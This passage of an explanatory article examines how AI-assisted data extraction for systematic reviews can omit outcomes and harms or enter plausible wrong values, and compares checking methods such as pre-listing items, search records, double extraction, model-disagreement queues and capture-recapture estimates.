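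In the invented review, overlooking four events in the drug group and none in the placebo group is enough to make the interval cross 1. Losing A and B had the same effect, but it removed 24 events, split between the two groups.

Extractors' omissions may not be random, even though extractors have no motive to hide harms. A drug group often has more kinds of adverse event than a placebo group, so there are more rows to miss. The two-year programme of AI-assisted extraction found that extraction was less complete for non-significant findings. If a model tends to skip those findings, the remaining results will exaggerate both benefits and harms.

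### Wrong values that look right

Many wrong values are far less conspicuous than the typing error in trial C. Suppose someone enters 5 instead of 10 for the drug group in trial D, perhaps by reading the placebo column twice. The trial's risk ratio becomes 1, the same as the true ratio in trial C, so nothing in the forest plot looks odd. The pooled interval includes 1, so this one plausible error damages the conclusion as much as losing the harms from two trials.

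Published meta-analyses can contain large errors. In one meta-analysis of heart failure, Xu and colleagues found that a trial with 68 cases had been entered as having 482, which was the number of people who had stopped treatment because of toxicity. *Unreliable Findings Due to Miscalculations and Errors* reanalyses a review of school programmes against obesity. After the data were corrected, the pooled difference in body mass index shrank from −0.39 to −0.04, and its interval included zero. *Inflated effect estimates for vitamin D supplementation* reports that errors in calculating effect sizes also inflated the effect estimates in a meta-analysis of vitamin D.

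So a reviewer can't rely on a forest plot to reveal either wrong or missing values. The review prints the 5, so outside critics can still check it against trial D's article after publication. But nothing in the review would lead them to the 24 serious events in the supplements of trials A and B.

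## Ways of checking that look for missing items

Guidance for review teams calls for complete data but gives little advice on finding what is missing. To find a missing row, someone has to read the study report and its supplements without assuming that the machine's table lists everything in them. Newer systems save time by sending a person only the cells where two models' outputs differ or a model's confidence is low. These systems find many errors but can overlook anything that every model missed.

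### What the guidance asks for

Cochrane's rule that two people must extract outcome data independently gives some protection against omissions. Another mandatory Cochrane standard covers the accuracy of numbers. Li and colleagues tell reviewers to compare the size and direction of each effect in the review with the original report, and to make sure that forest plots match the report. This catches typing errors and reversed signs, but it only checks results already in the review, so it can't reveal a result that nobody extracted.

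For rapid reviews, which take shortcuts to answer urgent questions within about six months, Cochrane lets one person extract the data and another verify them. Under its 2020 guidance, the second reviewer was to check all the extracted data for "correctness and completeness". Garritty, Hamel and colleagues (2024), in *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance for rapid reviews*, kept both requirements but limited them to critical data, with the rest to be checked if time allows. They add that the second reviewer needs to check the full texts but describe no procedure for finding missing data, so a checker could look up every extracted value in the full text and still miss every omission.

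Garritty and colleagues recommend including at most seven outcomes, covering both benefits and harms. That is few enough that a checker can realistically search every report for each one, but an unexpected harm will usually not be among them.

The main guidance on AI is RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis), which more than 30 authors from review organisations helped to write. In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair distinguish verification, in which people check the AI's outputs, from validation, in which a team tests whether a tool performs well enough for its particular review. They list data extraction under validation and say that the field has no agreed standard for how well a tool must perform. Cochrane is now comparing AI tools with human-only work in its own reviews, under the protocol *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated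 Review Methods (CESAR)*.

According to Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, RAISE recommends that people check a language model's extractions for both hallucinations and missing data. The guide adds that a team may skip full verification if validation shows that the tool is adequate. Nested Knowledge sells extraction software and describes its guide as an incomplete interpretation, so teams should read the original RAISE guidance. If the guide is right, a team could approve a tool after validating it on a fixed list of fields, without finding out which adverse events it omits.

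In a joint position statement, Cochrane and three other review organisations allow review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review (Flemyng et al., 2025). Authors should also describe any steps they took to verify the output, but the statement doesn't specify any steps for checking completeness.

### Listing what the trial contains before seeing the table

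In one method, the checker goes through the registry entry, protocol, article and supplements before opening the machine's table, and lists the treatment groups, outcomes, time points, subgroups and harms. The checker then looks for each item in the table and extracts the data for any that are missing.

In the hypothetical migraine trial, the list would include liver injury, from the supplement, and the number of people who stopped treatment, from the flow diagram. Comparing the list with the table would also reveal the invented subgroup result, which has a row in the table but is not on the list. The comparison would not catch the wrong event count, because the list contains names and not numbers, so the checker still has to verify the displayed values separately.

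Someone who sees the extracted table before listing what the trial measured may assume that its rows cover everything. Software could hide the table until the checker submits the list. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to three AI agents. The third must extract the data itself before it can see the other two agents' answers. The system withholds those answers instead of relying on an instruction to ignore them. The paper doesn't report how much this ordering improves the results.

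Listing the names of a trial's groups, outcomes and time points takes less time than extracting its numbers. A trial with two groups, three outcomes and two time points can need 36 numbers but only seven names. The checker still has to read every document.

Li and colleagues recommend describing only the protocol's outcomes in detail, but say that a complete list of the names of all outcomes measured can help reviewers judge whether trialists withheld results. The list can also help a team work out why an outcome is missing from its table. The trialists probably left it out if it is in the registry entry but not in the article or supplements, and the extractor missed it if it is in the article.

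Registry entries and protocols are a better source for planned outcomes than for harms. Trialists learn of most adverse events from open-ended questions or from participants who mention them spontaneously, so a protocol can't name these events in advance. Li and colleagues warn that a registry entry may include only harms that affected more than a certain share of participants, such as 5%. Yet the registry entries for the trials of MDMA-assisted psychotherapy contained serious events that the articles lacked. A checker who wants a full list of harms therefore needs the results from every available document. Clinical study reports are the most detailed, with an account of every serious adverse event, but they can run to thousands of pages and are usually not public.

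The evidence for listing facts before checking them is indirect. Fox and colleagues found that models caught more omissions in clinical notes when they listed the facts and checked them one by one, but a person checking data extracted from a trial report has different strengths and a longer document to read.

### A search record for every "not reported"

Li and colleagues tell extractors to record where in a report they found each piece of information. An item marked "not reported" has no such location, so the equivalent is a record of where someone looked for it.

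The record might list "results text and all tables" as the places searched for the number of people who stopped taking the migraine tablet. A second person could see at once that nobody had looked at the flow diagram, which contains the number.

EviSearch requires a record of this kind from its models. A model that answers "not reported" must list the pages it read and describe what they contain on the subject. Some of these answers are still wrong, because a model can read the right page and overlook the number. Models can also cite pages inaccurately, as Claude did when it checked the extraction for a scoping review. A search record can therefore show that a search was incomplete, but it can't confirm that the model searched carefully.

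Writing a separate record for each empty cell would take a long time in a sparse table. In the EviSearch test, the first two agents both left about 64 of the 133 cells for each trial (48%) empty. A checker could instead read each document once, looking for all the missing items, and record which sections, tables and figures they read. Only the most important blanks, such as deaths and serious adverse events, would then need their own records.

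More specific labels would also help, because "not reported", "reported in a form we can't use" and "not yet searched for" need different responses. Li and colleagues suggest "cannot tell" for marking questions to ask the trialists. They also say that when a report doesn't mention adverse events, it is usually safest to assume the trialists didn't report them, not that none occurred. A clear label makes it less likely that someone will later record a blank as zero events.

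This method finds false "not reported" entries but not missing rows. The liver injury has no cell, so nobody has to justify leaving it out. A team can partly solve this by adding a question to every form, such as "Which serious adverse events occurred, and where did you look?" The extractor then has to fill in a cell for the open list, and the checker has to check it. Similarly, Li and colleagues recommend an "other, specify" option for closed questions because the anticipated list of answers may be incomplete.

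### Extracting independently and comparing

Double extraction can reveal errors of omission and commission without a separate search for omissions. According to Li and colleagues, most disagreements occur because one extractor made a mistake, and they are easy to resolve. Trials on real extractions support this method, but it takes longer than verification.

Replacing one of the two extractors with a model saves one person's work, but the other person still has to read every report in full. Li and colleagues suggested in 2019 that automated extraction might first be used to check manual extraction, before replacing it.

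A compromise that takes less work is to extract the outcomes and harms independently and have a checker verify the rest. The independent extractor would still have to read the results and supplements, which contain most of the items on open lists, but could skip details such as funding and trial sites.

Software can easily compare two extractions on a fixed form by matching the cells. For an open list of harms, someone has to decide whether one extractor's "sedation" is the same harm as the other's "somnolence". A careless decision can hide a missing row or produce two rows for one harm.

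### Sending disagreements between models to a person

EviSearch replaces both independent extractors with models and has a person review only the doubtful cells. Ahuja and colleagues tested it on trials of one type of advanced prostate cancer, using a form with 133 fields. One agent receives the whole publication, including page images, while another starts without it and has to search the text.

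The two agents read the publication differently, so they should make different errors. For example, the searching agent can't see a value that appears only in a figure, so the two will disagree if the other agent finds it. The third agent then compares their answers with its own and chooses one. A verifier, also a model, rereads the page cited for each value and tries to reproduce the value. The person receives the cells on which the first two agents disagreed and those whose values the verifier couldn't reproduce.

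Without human review, the table was 91.70% accurate. The review queue contained 15.6% of the cells and 40% of the errors, and correcting those errors would raise accuracy to 95.22%. Reviewing the same number of cells at random would raise it to only 93.00%. If the person also reviewed every cell that the first two agents had both left empty, accuracy would reach 98.04%, but the person would be reviewing 63.4% of the table.

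These figures make it possible to work out where the accuracy was lost:

| Cells | Number per trial | Accuracy gained by correcting them | Average loss per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the review queue | 21 | 3.5 points | 23% |
| Left empty by both agents | 64 | 2.8 points | 6% |
| The rest, on which the agents agreed | 49 | 2.0 points | 5% |

About a third of the lost accuracy (2.8 of 8.3 points) came from cells that both agents had left empty. Most of these errors were probably false "not reported" entries. Blanks accounted for this much of the loss mainly because there were so many of them, since an agreed blank was only slightly more likely to be wrong than an agreed value.

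Some omissions still show up as disagreements, because a cell that only one agent fills goes into the queue. But omissions that both agents share take more work to find. About 27% of the queued cells contained an error, so a person who reviews 21 of them would find about six. If each wrong blank scores zero, the same person would have to examine 64 blanks to find about four more. The person would also have to search the publication, because there would be no highlighted passage to check.

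The accuracy figures after review are upper limits, because Ahuja and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would correct every error in the inspected cells. The experiments with planted errors suggest that real checkers would miss many errors. The test also covers only one disease, and Claude Opus 5, not people, did the scoring.

A strict check for wrong values can create omissions. One version of EviSearch rejected any value that the verifier couldn't reproduce. Of the values it removed for this reason, 53% were correct, but the verifier had failed to find them on the page. Ahuja and colleagues now keep such values and send them to the reviewer. Human checkers should do the same with a value they can't locate, at least until someone else has looked for it.

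EviSearch could not have revealed a missing row in this test, because every item had one of the 133 fields. If a form has no field for liver injury, neither agent looks for it, so they cannot disagree about it. Even with a field, both agents would answer "not reported" if the injury was described only in a supplement that neither had received.

### Accepting confident values unseen

Another way to save time is to rely on one model's confidence. *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, presented by Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues at a 2026 conference, describes software that either accepts an extracted value without a human check, sends it to a person, or hides it so that the person enters the value unaided. The researchers set the confidence thresholds on separate data, aiming for 95% accuracy.

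On 272 new fields, the software accepted 116 values, sent 154 to a person and hid two. Of the accepted values, 95.7% were correct and five were wrong. Final accuracy was 98.2% (267 of 272), with these five as the only remaining errors, because Nowak and colleagues, like Ahuja and colleagues, assumed that the person would correct every error in the values they were sent.

The results also show how many errors the person would have had to correct. Nowak and colleagues counted entering a value by hand as 1 unit of effort, confirming a correct value as 0.25 and correcting a wrong one as 1.25. The average was 0.248 units per field:

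- Total effort: 272 × 0.248 ≈ 67.5 units
- Two hidden fields entered by hand: 2 units
- Checking 154 values, at 0.25 each: 38.5 units
- Remaining effort, at 1 unit per wrong value: 27 units

About 27 of the 154 values sent to the person were wrong. Counting these, the software directed the person to most of the model's errors while reducing the number of checks by more than 40%.

It is unclear from the abstract whether the five remaining errors were wrong values or false "not reported" entries. If the software accepts high-confidence "not reported" entries the same way it accepts high-confidence numbers, a false one can enter the table without anyone looking for the data. A team could avoid this by accepting high-confidence values but having a person check every "not reported" entry for deaths, serious adverse events and the primary outcome.

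The effort figures also suit displayed values better than blanks. A person can quickly compare a number with the right passage, so the figure of 0.25 seems reasonable there. Confirming that an item is truly not reported means searching the whole report, which could take longer than entering a number. The saving will be smaller if a form has many blanks and the checker tests them properly.

A missing row has no value, so it has no confidence score. The software could work perfectly on all 272 fields and still give no warning that a liver injury occurred in a trial.

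### Estimating what two lists missed

If two people extract data from the same report independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many items both missed. Suppose one person finds 18 outcomes and harms in a trial and another finds 15, with 12 in common. Together they found 18 + 15 − 12 = 21.

The second person found 12 of the first person's 18 items, or two-thirds. If that person also found two-thirds of everything in the report, then 15 is two-thirds of the true total:

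18 × 15 / 12 = 22.5

The estimate is therefore that one or two items are still missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations, and review teams have used it to estimate how many studies a literature search missed. The calculation partly answers Chen and colleagues' argument about lists, because a second, independent list provides some information about what is absent, which checking the entries on one list does not.

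The calculation assumes that items on the first list are no easier for the second person to find than other items. This is rarely true of trial reports, because some results are prominent and others are buried. Suppose that the trial really has 30 items:

| Items in the report | True number | First person finds | Second person finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the main results table | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
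| Scattered through the text and supplement | 20 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 15 | 12 |

The two people work independently, and they share two of the scattered items, as expected by chance (20 × 40% × 25%). Their lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the estimate is again 22.5. That estimate implies that one or two items are missing, but nine are. The prominent items increase the overlap, which makes it look as if both people found nearly everything.

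Estimating the number of scattered items separately would solve the problem in this example, since 8 × 5 / 2 = 20. But it is hard to know in advance which items are difficult to find, and an estimate based on so few shared items is unstable. With three shared items instead of two, the estimate would fall to 13.3.

If neither person opens the supplement, its items appear on neither list and can't affect the overlap, so no adjustment helps. Two models given the same files have this problem too, and they may also overlook the same passages. In the orthopaedics audit, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to fail on the same fields.

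The estimate can also be too high. If the three items that only the second person listed were made up, that person found 12 real items, all of which the first person also found. The estimate then drops to 18 × 12 / 12 = 18, with nothing missing. Different names for the same harm also raise the estimate, because they make the overlap look too small. A team therefore has to remove false entries and match the names before calculating.

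An estimate of how many items a report contains is best used as a warning. If it is well above the number found, someone should read the report again, but an estimate close to that number does not show that the list is complete.

EviSearch produces two independent extractions of each trial, but Ahuja and colleagues use them only to find disagreements and don't calculate this estimate. The estimate would indicate how many of the form's 133 fields had data that both agents overlooked, but not how many harms had no field. Estimating the number of harms without a field would require both agents to make open lists of harms.

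### Reporting omissions and wrong values separately

A single accuracy figure can hide what kind of errors remain. In the EviSearch test, Claude rated each cell for correctness and for completeness, then averaged the two ratings, so a correct but half-complete answer scored 0.75. Ahuja and colleagues report only the combined result, so readers can't tell how much of the 8.3% loss came from incomplete answers.

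Correct blanks also count toward accuracy. Nearly half the cells in that test were left empty by both agents, most of them correctly, so a completely empty table would probably have been more than 40% accurate.

Gartlehner's classification in the working reviews is a better model because it counts missed data separately from other errors. Teams could improve it by separating false "not reported" entries from missing rows, because each takes a different check to find.

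They should also report the errors before and after checking. Li and colleagues recommend keeping the data as originally extracted alongside the agreed version, and with AI this means saving the model's draft. For the migraine trial, with a checker who verifies every displayed value but doesn't look for missing data, the report would be:

| Error | In the model's draft | After checking |
|---|---|---|
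| Wrong value | 1 | 0 |
| Invented result | 1 | 0 |
| False "not reported" | 1 | 1 |
| Missing row | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy, counting all of these errors | 81% (17 of 21) | 90% (18 of 20) |

The checker removed every wrong entry but found none of the missing data, as the rows above the accuracy figures show. The accuracy figures alone would suggest that the check was successful.

A real team doesn't know the answers in advance, so it would have to estimate the last two rows from a sample. Someone who hasn't seen the table would extract data from scratch from a random selection of studies, including their supplements. This could also be part of the validation that RAISE calls for. Thomas and Hair warn that evaluating an extraction tool often requires manual review to determine the type and severity of errors.

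A small sample may contain too few rare harms to show how often they are missed. If the sample contains 30 serious adverse events and the checked table has all of them, the true omission rate could still be 10%. A process that misses one event in ten would find all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The team should report the number of events in the sample as well as the percentage missed.

Besides saying that a person verified the AI's output, the methods section of the review should state which documents the checker read, whether the checker made a list of expected items before seeing the table, and how many items the checker added and how many they corrected. If a checker corrected 40 values and added none, either the model's draft was complete or nobody looked for missing items.
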